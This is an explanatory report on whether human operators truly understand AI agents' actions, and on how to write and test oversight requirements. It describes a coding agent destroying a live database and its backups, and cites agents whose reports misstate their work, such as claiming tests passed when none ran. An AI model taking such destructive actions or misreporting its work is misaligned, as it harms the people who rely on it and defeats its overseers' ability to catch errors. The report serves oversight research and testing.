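# Human understanding of AI actions as a safety requirement: how to test it and why it may fail

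## What it means to understand an AI system's actions

An AI agent is a system, usually built around a large language model, that takes a goal from a user, plans how to reach it and carries out the plan with software tools. It may run commands, edit files, browse websites or send messages. Many arguments that agents are safe to use rely on a person who watches the work and can halt it, on the assumption that this person understands what the agent is doing. This is an empirical assumption, which may be true or false for any given person and agent. It becomes a safety requirement once a developer or deployer states it openly and has to show that it is true.

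A case from 26 February 2026 shows how the assumption can fail. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, Alexey Grigorev describes using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move a website to Amazon's cloud. The agent used Terraform, a program that builds and removes cloud infrastructure and records what it has built in a state file. Grigorev had left the state file on his old computer, so Terraform began to build everything anew. He noticed the long list of new resources, stopped the agent and told it to find and delete the duplicates. Meanwhile, he fetched an archive containing the old state file and pointed the agent to it for comparison. About an hour into the work, the agent wrote that it would run "terraform destroy", which removes everything listed in the state file, because Terraform could most cleanly remove what it had built. This seemed logical to Grigorev, so he let it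 run. He had not noticed that the agent had unpacked the archive and replaced the current state file with the old one, which covered his live course platform. The command deleted the platform's network and servers, a database with two and a half years of student work, and the automatic backups. Amazon restored the database a day later from a copy that Grigorev could not see.

Grigorev's consent protected no one because he lacked one fact about the agent's last few minutes of work, and so did not understand what its next command would do. More knowledge of Terraform would hardly have helped, since he teaches it in his own courses, according to Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?* The trouble began with the setup mistake on the new laptop, to which Fortune (2026) traces the loss, but he had caught that mistake and acted on it before the deletion.

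### Operators, actions, trajectories and traces

An operator is a person responsible for supervising an AI system while it works, with the power to stop or correct it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) similarly defines human oversight as supervision by at least one person who typically has authority to influence the system's operations or effects. Grigorev was the operator, the user and the owner of the data, but in a larger organisation these may be three people.

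An action is one step by which the system changes or queries something outside itself, such as running a command or sending a message. The whole sequence of actions on one task is a trajectory. Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, write it as τ = (s₀, a₀, o₀, s₁, a₁, o₁, …, s_T), where s is the agent's internal state at each step, a is its action and o is what it then observes. They define success and failure for the trajectory as a whole. *AgentHorizon* (2026), a study of automated judges for computer-using agents, also evaluates the whole sequence, by whether it fulfils the user's request. The failures it lists are a wrong input, an overlooked constraint and an action that nobody asked for.

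Operators usually see a record of an agent's trajectory rather than the trajectory itself. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) calls this record a trace, and it consists of actions, stated reasons, summaries and screenshots. A trace can be wrong. In one of the paper's sessions, a participant had an agent put a pizza in an online shopping cart, and the agent also added extra items. The participant read in the log that the agent had added three items and believed it, but the cart in the browser held two.

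Agents' reports often leave out most of what they did. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared coding agents' closing reports with their tool-call logs in 5,851 sessions of real developers. On average, a report referred to about one action in eleven. Some omission is inevitable, since the median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. A report of "All tests pass" is harder to excuse when the agent had run no tests. Reports also resembled the original plan more closely the further the agent had strayed from it, so people who rely on the report are least able to tell what happened when the agent improvised.

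Showing operators everything does not solve this. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a primer from the research institute Data & Society, cites a system of five cooperating agents that exchanged 90 messages to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The log ran to 7,230 words.

### Four levels of understanding

Human factors research had a theory of this kind of knowledge long before language models. In *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*, Endsley (1995) modelled how people keep track of a changing situation while making decisions in it, and identified attention and working memory as the critical limits. Her model has three levels: perceiving the basic elements of the situation, comprehending what they mean together, and projecting what will happen in the near future.

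*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), a US Army Research Laboratory report, applied Endsley's scheme to the supervision of robots and other autonomous agents. Its model sorts the information an interface should give the operator into three levels: the agent's current state, goals and proposed actions (level 1); its reasoning and the constraints it takes into account (level 2); and the outcomes it predicts, with their likelihood and uncertainty (level 3). Endsley's levels build on one another, but Chen and colleagues allow an interface to leave one out, because an operator under time pressure may need only the proposed action and its projected outcome.

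The middle level of Endsley's model covers what the elements of a situation mean together. In adapting the model, Chen and colleagues replaced this with the agent's reasoning, and none of their levels covers what a long series of actions means as a whole. That question deserves its own level when an agent takes dozens of steps. The rest of this report therefore uses a scheme that takes its first three questions from their transparency model and adds this one as a fourth. Like Endsley's model, the scheme describes what a person knows rather than what a screen displays.

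| Level | The operator's question | The answer just before the deletion | What Grigorev believed |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the system did | Which actions has it taken, and on what? | It had put the old state file in place of the current one | It was still deleting duplicates |
| Why it did it | Which goal and reasons led to the action? | Its stated reason was a cleaner removal; why it swapped the files is unknown | The stated reason, which he found logical |
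| What will follow | What will the next action change? | The live platform and its backups would go | Only the duplicates would go |
| What its actions amount to | What have all the actions brought about together? | A cleanup had turned into the removal of a working platform | A false start was being tidied up |

Missing one action undermined all of Grigorev's later answers except the one about reasons, for which he had only the agent's own explanation. The levels are still worth distinguishing because an operator can succeed at one and fail at another. Knowing what the command was about to remove would have been enough for Grigorev to prevent the deletion, even if he didn't know the agent's motives. Reasons matter more for the next run, because an operator who knows why an agent swapped two files can guess where it will do so again.

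A correct result also does not show that the operator knows what the system did. Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory where researchers asked an agent to compare the movement of fruit flies with a light on and with it off. The agent should have computed an average for each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used a single fly to represent them all. That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted tolerance, and the researchers found the error only when they reviewed the agent's steps.

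The fourth level is the least familiar, and the case shows why it is difficult. Unpacking an archive is harmless on its own, and Grigorev had asked for the duplicates to be removed, but doing both in that order destroyed the platform. Grigorev had also contributed by putting the new site into the same Terraform setup as the course platform, against the agent's advice, to save perhaps five or ten dollars a month. As a result, one list covered both.

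### Approval, trust and the feeling of understanding

A person can approve an AI system's action without having taken in what it is, so an automatically logged approval does not prove understanding. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the product approve 97 percent of the permission requests it shows them. That figure proves little by itself, because most requests concern harmless commands. But in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, one request in each session was replaced by a plainly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after fifty or more requests, which fits what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. Anthropic published the result to support replacing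 these requests with an automated check, and the testers had no project of their own at stake, so the exact rate may not carry over to developers at work.

Trust is a willingness to rely on a system, and Chen and colleagues call it calibrated when it matches how reliable the system is. An operator who knows that an agent goes wrong in one run out of fifty can have perfectly calibrated trust in it and still not know whether the current run has gone wrong. Chen and colleagues also warn that better information should reduce trust when it reveals that a system is unreliable. *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency For Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* summarises later experiments on their model, in which operators performed better with more transparent agents and also found them more trustworthy. Even so, a rise in trust does not show that operators understand the system better.

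Operators can also sincerely believe they understand an agent's actions when they don't, which is harder to notice. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a new interface that set out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and had twelve people use it to look for errors. They found errors faster, but their accuracy hardly changed (Hedges' g, a difference measured in standard deviations, was 0.18). When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right than people using the older display (g = 0.85). With only twelve participants, the sizes of these effects are uncertain. Participants in these studies who accepted a wrong answer often pointed to the "reasonable" process behind it, and Grigorev gave much the same reason for letting the command run.

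### Actions and internal computation

Understanding what a system does differs from understanding how its model computes. Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Agentic Systems*, define interpretability as a person's ability to understand the cause of a decision or the logic of a model. Its most ambitious branch, mechanistic interpretability, tries to reverse-engineer the internal circuits that produce a behaviour. Chaduvula and colleagues observe that this work explains a single inference step, while operators ask about behaviour across many steps, such as why the agent dropped a strategy or carried a false belief from one step to the next.

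Their own experiments test simpler methods, which score how much each input feature contributed to an output. The scores were stable on a classification task. On two benchmarks for agents, they showed which kinds of behaviour correlated with success overall, but could not reliably identify the constraint that a particular failed run had violated. Using a language model to grade the execution traces against a list of behavioural rules worked better. By its grading, agents lost track of the state of their task 2.7 times as often in failed runs as in successful ones. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (2026) also analyses traces, using a tool that labels the thought and the action in each turn and attaches the passage that supports the label. Neither study set out to test mechanistic methods, so the results don't show what those methods might achieve with agents.

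How much interpretability can help depends on the level of understanding. A complete log is better evidence of what the system did than any view of the model's internals. What will follow from an action depends largely on facts outside the model. Grigorev, for example, could not have learned which servers were on the old list from even a perfect account of Claude's computation. Interpretability has the most to offer an operator on the question of why the system acted, because evidence from inside the model could in principle confirm or refute an agent's stated reasons. As Chaduvula and colleagues stress, those reasons, including the agent's chain of thought (the text that a reasoning model writes for itself before it answers or acts), need not reflect what caused the action.

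### The safety argument

The case for relying on operators has the following steps.

1. An agent does harm through its actions, and the operator has the means and the time to stop or reverse them.
2. The operator will use those means against a harm only after recognising it.
3. The operator will recognise it only by reading the actions correctly, at whichever of the four levels the harm shows.
4. Operators therefore protect people only as far as they read the system's actions correctly.

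Passi and Singh argue that a pause button doesn't help a user who cannot tell when to press it. They divide effective oversight into four components: knowledge of the system's capabilities and limits, observation of its actions, control over its behaviour, and timely intervention when it fails. Intervention depends on the other three. In the products they have observed, builders put most effort into intervention and sometimes control, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of what the agent has done.

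On this argument, an overseer must read the system's actions correctly, but that is not enough. Sterz and colleagues, who consider the oversight duties in the European Union's AI Act, require four things of an effective overseer: causal power over the system or its effects, epistemic access (enough knowledge of the situation to reduce the risk, though not perfect knowledge), self-control, and fitting intentions. An operator who sees the danger may lack a working stop button, or may be too bored to press one.

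The argument is also compatible with safeguards that do not require anyone to understand the system's actions. After the incident, Grigorev turned on deletion protection and set up backups that Terraform cannot reach, and both work whether or not anyone reads the trace. He also stopped letting agents run Terraform commands and now reviews every plan himself. This review works only if he reads the plans correctly.

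Even operators who read individual actions well can miss harm that results from many actions together and is not visible in any one of them. Future systems may also act on knowledge that their operators lack. Operators would then need further help to judge an action, even with a complete and accurate trace. That help could come from other AI systems, for instance (amplified oversight).

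## Stating the requirement so that it can be tested

Several laws and technical rules already require people to understand the machines they supervise, but some define that understanding more precisely than others. If a rule requires only "appropriate" understanding, an auditor has no criterion for failing an operator.

### The duties in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act imposes most of its duties on "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, education, credit scoring and medicine. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition of the Act's rule on human oversight, has the text as it stood on 27 July 2026. The provider, meaning the company that puts a system on the market, must supply it in a form that enables overseers to do the following:

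- understand its relevant capacities and limits, and monitor it well enough to detect anomalies;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse that output;
- stop the system safely.

Correct interpretation is the easiest of the mental duties to test, because an examiner can usually establish what an output means and compare the overseer's reading with it. To test knowledge of a system's limits, the examiner can ask the overseer to predict which tasks the system will fail, then run the tasks. Awareness of automation bias is much harder to test, because a person can define the bias correctly and still accept a wrong answer. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, discuss how difficult this duty is to enforce and argue that the Act's focus on providers does not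 adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. An examiner would do better to measure the bias itself by counting how often overseers accept wrong outputs.

The word "enabled" also limits what a test can prove. A provider might satisfy Article 14 even though a particular overseer understands very little, so an overseer's failure is evidence, but not proof, that the provider has breached it. Articles 13 and 26 fill part of this gap. Article 13 obliges the provider to describe the oversight measures in its instructions, including any technical aids for interpreting the output. Article 26 obliges the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. None of the three articles sets a score or a time limit.

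In 2026 EU lawmakers postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026, *Regulating AI Agents*). Even then, the duties will not cover many agents. An agent counts as high-risk only if it falls under certain EU product-safety laws or is used in one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice. A coding agent that maintains an online shop will usually meet neither condition, so the company that uses it has to write its own requirement. Gardhouse and colleagues also think the Act's approach to oversight is poorly suited to systems built to work largely without people.

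Technical standards could supply the missing detail. In April 2025 the European bodies CEN and CENELEC and the international bodies ISO and IEC were still drafting theirs. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, expected compliance testing to fall between checklists and experiments. With a checklist, testers might check whether the overseer is adequately trained or whether a stop button exists. In an experiment, overseers would monitor a system for a set period while testers recorded which errors they detected and whether they overrode the right outputs. Experiments cost more, need people trained in empirical methods, and may not carry over from one workplace to another. Langer and colleagues suggested combining the two, for instance by adding an experiment when a checklist gives no clear result.

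That combination could easily miss the problem. A checklist on training would clearly show that the overseer attended the course, so it would never trigger the experiment that might show they had learned nothing. Langer and colleagues themselves warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant, especially when a company justifies its choices afterwards.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, comes closer to an actual test. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) observes that operators become less vigilant when errors are rare, and recommends simulated anomalies as a remedy. This approach is based on Threat Image Projection, used in X-ray screening, in which software inserts fictional threats at unpredictable intervals and immediately shows the screener whether they caught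 each one. Because the location of each inserted threat is known, every response can be marked right or wrong.

Agreement rates lack that advantage. The same paper cites an external audit of Viogén, a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95 percent of cases. The officers may have been deferring to the system, or it may have been right 95 percent of the time. Only a ground truth, an independently established answer for each case, could distinguish these explanations.

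The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) turns the advice into items for institutions to tick off. Institutions should regularly inject anomalies and record how accurately and quickly operators respond. They should also re-evaluate oversight whenever the system changes, since an update can make earlier training obsolete. But the EDPS offers the checklist for self-assessment, not formal compliance. It has no pass marks, so an institution could tick the anomaly item even if its operators missed every anomaly.

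### Aircraft, medical devices and weapons

Aircraft manufacturers have worked under a rule like this for more than a decade. US regulation 25.1302, *Installed systems and equipment for use by the flightcrew* (eCFR), requires them to show that trained crews can safely perform every task the cockpit equipment involves. Equipment behaviour that matters to those tasks must be "predictable and unambiguous", and crews must be able to intervene. *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, from the European aviation regulator EASA, has a nearly identical provision.

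The US Federal Aviation Administration's circular *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew* (2013) calls for displays that let crews know what an automated system is doing, what it is trying to do, and what it will do next. Crews do not have to know the system's functional logic. These three kinds of knowledge correspond closely to the first three levels of understanding in the scheme above. The fourth level, what a long series of actions amounts to, has no counterpart in the circular.

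A manufacturer can show compliance in several ways, from a written comparison with an approved design to tests in a simulator or in flight. The FAA expects more rigour for designs that are new, complex or closely tied to other systems. For a new way of managing displayed information, the manufacturer should have crews work through typical scenarios in a simulator or an aircraft, because analysis on paper is not enough. In a formal test, the equipment matches the final design and an FAA official attends. The manufacturer and the FAA agree on the scenarios beforehand, and the manufacturer must decide who takes part and how much training they get. There is no general pass mark, so the FAA judges each case on the evidence.

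The circular also limits where the rule applies. The clause on predictable behaviour does not cover yaw dampers and digital engine controllers, which run with little or no human involvement. Crews therefore have to understand a system's behaviour only where safety depends on how they respond to it.

US medical-device regulation focuses on critical tasks, which are those that could seriously harm someone if the user performs them wrongly or not at all. According to FDA Law Blog's *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information*, manufacturers whose devices involve new or affected critical tasks should submit a report that includes validation testing with users. Other manufacturers can explain why their device has no critical tasks, or why a modification doesn't affect any.

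The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued a new edition of its main guidance on such tests, *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2026), in August. The previous edition, from 2016, recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users, so a device for both nurses and patients needs at least 30. Testers watch for errors and near misses as participants use the finished device under realistic conditions, and question them on what they need to know. Even if the score were 95 percent, the manufacturer would have to investigate each error on a critical task and either show that the remaining risk is acceptable or change the design.

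Military rules are much looser about operators. DoD Directive 3000.09, the US Defense Department's policy on autonomous weapons, requires an interface that is "readily understandable to trained operators". It gives the example of clearly indicating which actions the operator must perform and which the weapon will perform. The directive also requires realistic testing of the weapons, but it sets no required score for operators' understanding. Its best-known phrase, which dates from the 2012 version, is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Human Rights Watch (2023) criticises the department for not clarifying such ambiguities when it revised the directive. A broad phrase may suit a policy that covers many kinds of weapon, but each weapon then needs its own measurable version.

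| Rule | What is under test | On whom | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Whether the system enables people to understand, monitor and stop it | The people assigned to oversee it | No threshold in the Act |
| US aircraft rule 25.1302 | Whether equipment lets crews do their tasks safely | Crews with training on the equipment | No fixed score; the FAA judges the evidence case by case |
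| US medical-device guidance (2016 edition) | Critical tasks on the finished device | At least 15 people per user group | A use error that leaves an unacceptable risk |
| DoD Directive 3000.09 | The weapon in realistic conditions; whether operators can readily understand its interface | Trained operators | No comprehension score |

The aviation and medical tests evaluate a design. Their participants stand in for everyone who will later use it, and if participants get confused, the manufacturer has to change something. Threat Image Projection evaluates the individual screener. A company that deploys an agent needs to test both the display and the operators, since a bad display or an operator who never learned the system can cause a failure even when the other is good.

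### The parts of a testable requirement

These precedents suggest what a company must specify before its requirement can be tested. It should first name the operators whose approval the safety case relies on. Aviation rules assume a trained crew, so results from tests under those rules hold only for people with that training. Similarly, a test of the three engineers who set up the agent provides little evidence about whether a colleague who covers for them at weekends would understand its actions.

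The company then has to choose which actions the requirement covers. An agent may take hundreds of actions in a day, most of them harmless, and an operator who had to understand each one would have no time for the few that matter. The medical definition of a critical task gives a workable rule, which is to include an action if misunderstanding it could lead to serious harm. The aviation exemption for automatic systems suggests a second rule, which is to leave out an action if a technical barrier already prevents the harm, as when an agent works on a disposable copy of a database, because safety then doesn't depend on the operator's understanding.

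For each of these actions, the requirement has to specify a level of understanding. Testers can check whether an operator knows what the agent did and what its next action will change by comparing the operator's answers with logs and the state of the systems. It is harder to check whether the operator knows why the agent acted, because testers often have only the agent's own account to compare the answer with. They can get around this by planting the cause themselves, for example a misleading file, but a requirement that many people must meet is safer if it doesn't depend on the agent's motives. The requirement should include the fourth level whenever harmless actions could combine into a harmful one.

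The conditions of the test matter as much as its content. An operator who reads a plan correctly given half an hour in a quiet room may misread it with three minutes and two other agents waiting. The EDPS checklist covers such conditions with limits on workload per shift and measurements of reaction time. The test should use the same trace and tools as the job, with a time limit based on how long operators take in practice. It should also run long enough for habit to set in, because Anthropic's testers refused a dangerous command less often late in a session.

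A pass mark has to cover both the hit rate, which is the share of faulty trajectories that an operator flags, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of sound trajectories that the operator flags by mistake. If only the hit rate counted, anyone could score 100 percent by flagging everything. The requirement can also treat some errors as too serious to be offset by good results elsewhere, as medical testing does.

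Every result also holds only for a limited time. Langer and colleagues leave open how often to repeat an empirical test, and whether an update or a change of staff should trigger one. The medical rule, under which a modification matters if it affects critical tasks, works for a device whose behaviour stays the same between versions. It is less reassuring for an agent, because a new model can make different mistakes with the same tools and permissions. A change of model should therefore trigger a retest even if the operator's screen looks the same.

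### An example for a coding agent

Suppose a company lets a coding agent work on the servers and customer database behind its online shop. Its policy might read: "Qualified staff maintain appropriate understanding of the agent's activities and exercise effective oversight at all times." Grigorev teaches Terraform and was watching his coding agent work when he lost his database, so he could have claimed to meet this policy.

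A version that people can fail is longer.

1. **Operators.** This requirement covers every engineer who may approve the agent's actions on live systems. Nobody approves such an action before passing the test.
2. **Actions.** It covers any action that deletes or overwrites customer data, changes infrastructure or access rights, switches off a backup or an alarm, or sends data outside the company.
3. **Understanding.** Before approving such an action, the operator can state what it will change, whether the company can undo the change, and which of the agent's earlier actions affect the result. The operator can also state whether the work as a whole still serves the assigned task.
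4. **Conditions.** The test runs on a copy of the live systems, with the usual trace and tools and three minutes for each decision. Each operator supervises twenty trajectories of about twenty minutes, in four sittings. Ten of them contain one planted fault each, an error that the testers put there on purpose, and some of these faults come late in a sitting.
5. **Pass mark.** The operator stops at least nine of the ten faulty trajectories before the harmful action runs, and correctly names what it would have changed. The operator stops at most two of the ten sound ones. Missing a fault that would have destroyed data beyond recovery means failing the test, whatever the other results.
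6. **Consequences.** An operator who fails may not approve these actions until they pass on new trajectories. If more than one operator in five fails, the agent loses its write access to live systems while the company reviews the display, the training and the agent's permissions.
7. **Retest.** Operators repeat the test every six months. They also repeat it before the company adopts a new model or changes the agent's tools, its permissions or the display of its trace.

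One of the planted faults could copy Grigorev's case, with the agent replacing the current state file with an old one and then proposing to remove "the duplicates". An operator who approves the command believing it will remove only duplicates fails the third clause, however experienced they are. An operator who stops the agent out of general unease also fails, because the fifth clause requires them to name what was at risk.

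These numbers are illustrative, and a company with more to lose should set stricter ones, but they rule out strategies that involve no judgment. An operator who approves everything catches no faults, one who stops everything raises ten false alarms, and one who tosses a coin for each trajectory would pass less than once in 1,700 attempts. Ten faults give only a rough estimate of an operator's true hit rate, so the pass mark has to allow for confidence intervals.

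The main objection to such a requirement is the amount of work it takes. Twenty trajectories of twenty minutes take each operator 6 hours and 40 minutes, so fifteen operators need 100 hours, not counting the time to build the copy of the live systems and plant the faults. Repeating the test for every new model may be more than a small company can manage. For updates, the company could run a shorter retest, with fewer trajectories aimed at the most destructive actions, and accept a less certain result. It could also reduce what the second clause covers by taking permissions away from the agent. For example, if the agent cannot delete backups, the company does not have to show that operators would notice it trying to.

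A company could also use a pass on this test as an excuse to run a bad agent. Under the EDPS checklist, however, a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm should not go into production until its makers have fixed it. If an agent goes wrong once a day, an operator who stops nine in ten faulty trajectories still lets one through about every ten days.

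## Designing the comprehension test

A comprehension test compares what operators say about a system's actions with answers the testers have established independently. There is no standard way to run one. Military systems under test commonly have to maintain or improve their users' situation awareness, but testers have no single standard method for measuring it, according to *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (Green, Armstrong and Mantua, 2023). A company that wants to know whether its engineers understand a coding agent has to design much of the test itself.

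That takes time, so the company may prefer to assume that its traces are clear, or to ask operators whether they understand them. Researchers have checked both shortcuts and found neither reliable.

### Why clear records and confident operators are not enough

A formal specification is a set of rules, written in mathematical logic, that a system's behaviour must satisfy. Robotics researchers often call such specifications interpretable because every symbol has a defined meaning. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made this kind of claim. None of these papers had tested it on anyone but their own authors.

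Siu and colleagues tested 62 people, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. Each participant judged 30 cases from a game of capture the flag. Each case showed the starting positions and the rules for the blue team's robots, and the participant had to say whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win. Participants who answered no then had to say whether no plan could obey the rules or some plan could obey them and still lose. The rules appeared as a raw formula, as indented English or as a decision tree (a branching diagram of conditions).

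On average, participants answered 45 percent of the cases correctly, and the format made no significant difference. Half of the specifications were valid, so a person who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50 percent. Participants leaned towards approval, doing well on valid specifications and badly on those that allowed the blue team to lose, perhaps because they stopped looking once they had found one winning plan. Those more familiar with formal methods scored slightly higher (a rank correlation of 0.28), but they were equally confident whether they were right or wrong.

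The participants were all new to this task, and Siu and colleagues do not claim that the result predicts how people would perform at work. Judging every plan that a set of rules permits is also harder than reading the trace of a single run. But the rules were no longer than a paragraph, which Siu told MIT News (2023) was "much shorter than anything you'd encounter in any real system". The study shows that a precise meaning does not guarantee that people will understand a record. Plain English does not guarantee it either, since participants preferred the English version but did no better with it.

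Asking operators how well they understand a system can be even more misleading. Gebellí, Garell and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Mental Models*, followed 31 nurses and nursing assistants for five weeks as they worked alongside a robot that patrolled patients' rooms and raised the alarm about falls. The staff repeatedly answered six multiple-choice questions about the robot, such as how it detects a closed door, and rated how sure they were of each answer. After an introductory tutorial, their average confidence on topics the tutorial had not covered rose from 0.16 to 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their test score on those topics went from 0.24 to 0.30, which was not a significant change. Guessing among five options would give 0.20.

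Over the following weeks, staff who had spent more hours logged in to the robot's app rated their understanding higher, even of features they had no way of learning about, but scored lower when tested on those features (r = −0.40). The exact correlations are uncertain because only about 15 people completed each round and the same people answered repeatedly. But Gebellí and colleagues offer a plausible explanation, which is that nothing the staff saw corrected their wrong beliefs, while daily contact with the robot made them feel more comfortable with it. Engineers who approve an agent's commands every day are in much the same position.

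Two other experiments also suggest that people's ratings are a poor guide to their performance. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) had students rate how well an explanation showed a model's reasons and then predict the model's behaviour, and found no evidence that higher ratings went with better predictions. In *Comparing Levels and Types of Situational-Awareness based Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Collaboration*, Daronnat, Azzopardi and Halvey had 180 people play a game in which they worked with an agent to defend cities from missiles, using one of six visual aids. Compared with their sessions without the aid, players who saw the order in which the agent planned to aim hit 9 percentage points fewer of the threatening missiles, while players whose display marked targets by priority hit 7 points more. Self-rated awareness did not differ significantly between the six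 groups.

Recording operators' confidence in each answer is still worthwhile, because an operator who is confident in a wrong answer will not ask a colleague for help.

### Choosing the trajectories

Suppose an engineer at the online shop asks the coding agent to free space on the database server by moving orders more than two years old to an archive. Before the run, testers changed the retention period in a settings file to 12 months. The agent reads the project's files and follows that setting instead of the request. It copies orders more than 12 months old, checks the copy and proposes to delete the originals. If the operator approves, customer service will no longer be able to see orders that are still under a two-year guarantee.

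The testers planted this fault in the agent's environment and let the agent act on it. They could instead have edited the trace of a sound run, but the edits might have introduced small contradictions that reveal the fault. With planting, though, the agent will sometimes ignore the misleading line, and the testers will have to run the task again.

Real work is the best source of tasks, because its recorded trajectories have the length, false starts and clutter that operators face. The test should cover each kind of action in the requirement, with some faults early in a trajectory and others late. It should also include enough runs in which the agent does something a sensible engineer would not. Otherwise, an operator can answer most questions by working out what the agent ought to have done. Hase and Bansal guarded against this in their experiments by including equal numbers of cases the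 model got right and cases it got wrong.

Testers also need to know whether the trace contains the answer. In a commentary for Garland and Endsley's *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness* (1995), Charles Billings discusses a distinction between ideal awareness, which matches the real situation perfectly; attainable awareness, which a perfect observer could reach with the information available; and actual awareness. A company can estimate attainable awareness by giving an expert the trace and unlimited time. If the expert cannot tell which orders the agent copied, the display is at fault and more training will not help. If the expert can tell but most operators cannot, the company should look at how it trains them and how it presents the information.

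### Establishing the ground truth

The agent's actions are the easiest thing to establish, as long as testers use the server and tool logs instead of the agent's report. Here, a query would also show that the archive holds every order more than 12 months old.

Testers can find out what an action will change by running it on a disposable copy of the system and listing the differences. The agent's next action is harder to establish, because a language model usually picks its words partly at random and may act differently from the same starting point. Testers can restore that point and let the agent continue, say, twenty times. If it proposes the deletion in nineteen runs, that is the correct answer. If it does so in eleven and asks the engineer for advice in nine, no single answer is correct, and the testers should drop the question or accept both. These methods have an advantage over older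 simulations of human work, where, according to *Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT)*, an experienced observer has to judge the answers to questions about the future at each stop.

The agent's reason for acting is the hardest thing to establish. If testers treated its stated reason as the correct answer, an operator could get full marks just by believing the agent.

A better method is to intervene on the possible causes:

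1. List the inputs that could have led to the action, such as the line in the settings file, the wording of the request and the amount of free disk space.
2. Restore the system to its state before the agent made the decision.
3. Change one of these inputs and leave everything else alone.
4. Run the agent many times with the original input and many times with the changed one.
5. Compare how often it takes the action in each case.

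Suppose the agent chooses the 12-month cutoff in 18 of 20 runs with the planted line, and in 1 of 20 when the line is changed to 24 months. The line was then a cause of its choice, whatever the agent wrote about it. If the counts were 18 and 17, the line made little or no difference, even if the agent cited it every time. Hase and Bansal likewise ask people to predict what a model will do with a changed input, then mark their predictions against what the model actually does.

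Such experiments can give misleading results. If a comment in the database code also mentions 12 months, either source may be enough to produce the cutoff, so changing only one may have no effect. Testers should therefore also change likely causes together. They should replace a line with a harmless alternative instead of deleting it, because the agent may react to the gap. Even a reliable result identifies only which inputs mattered, not how the model used them. That is often enough for an operator, because it indicates when the agent is likely to do the same thing again.

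No log entry records the overall effect of the actions, so two people who know the shop can each compare the final state with the request and write down a verdict before seeing any operator's answer. If they still disagree after discussing it, the trajectory is too ambiguous to use. They should check the supposedly sound trajectories just as carefully, because an agent can make a mistake that nobody planted. If they miss it, an operator who correctly reports the mistake will be marked as raising a false alarm.

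### Five types of question

The questions below all concern the archiving task, at the point where the agent has copied the orders but deleted nothing.

| Type | Sample question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Freezing the task | Which orders has the agent copied, and which has it deleted? | It has copied all orders more than 12 months old and deleted none |
| Predicting the next action | What will the agent do next, and to which data? | Propose deleting every order more than 12 months old from the live database |
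| Changing an input | If the settings file had given 36 months, which orders would the agent have copied? | Those more than 36 months old, as reruns confirmed |
| Explaining it back | In your own words, what has the agent done, why, and what does it mean for the shop? | An account that includes the wrong cutoff, where it came from and the orders at risk |
| Finding the fault | Would you approve the next action? If not, what is wrong with it? | No, because it would remove orders that the request meant to keep |

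**Freezing the task.** In Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), the experimenter pauses a simulation at a random moment, blanks the display and asks questions at all three of Endsley's levels, from perception to projection (*Cognitive States Matter*). The questions should be clear, relevant to the job and easy to mark right or wrong, according to *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars*. It adds that the method detects differences better when questions are asked during random pauses than when they are all asked at the end. *Measuring Situation Awareness*, which synthesizes 14 systematic reviews and compares 38 measurement tools, found the strongest evidence of validity for techniques that freeze the task, particularly SAGAT. These techniques also drew the most criticism for being hard to use.

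*The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, 2022) used SAGAT with 48 people who watched a player and a robot assistant in the video game Minecraft. The experimenters stopped the game every two minutes and asked three questions at each level. In each episode, people saw no explanation of the robot's behaviour, a short status phrase or the robot's full decision tree. Neither explanation significantly improved people's knowledge of the current state, which they could already see on the screen. Both improved their grasp of how the robot made decisions, and the tree also improved their predictions. If the experimenters had asked only about the current state, they would have found no significant benefit from either explanation.

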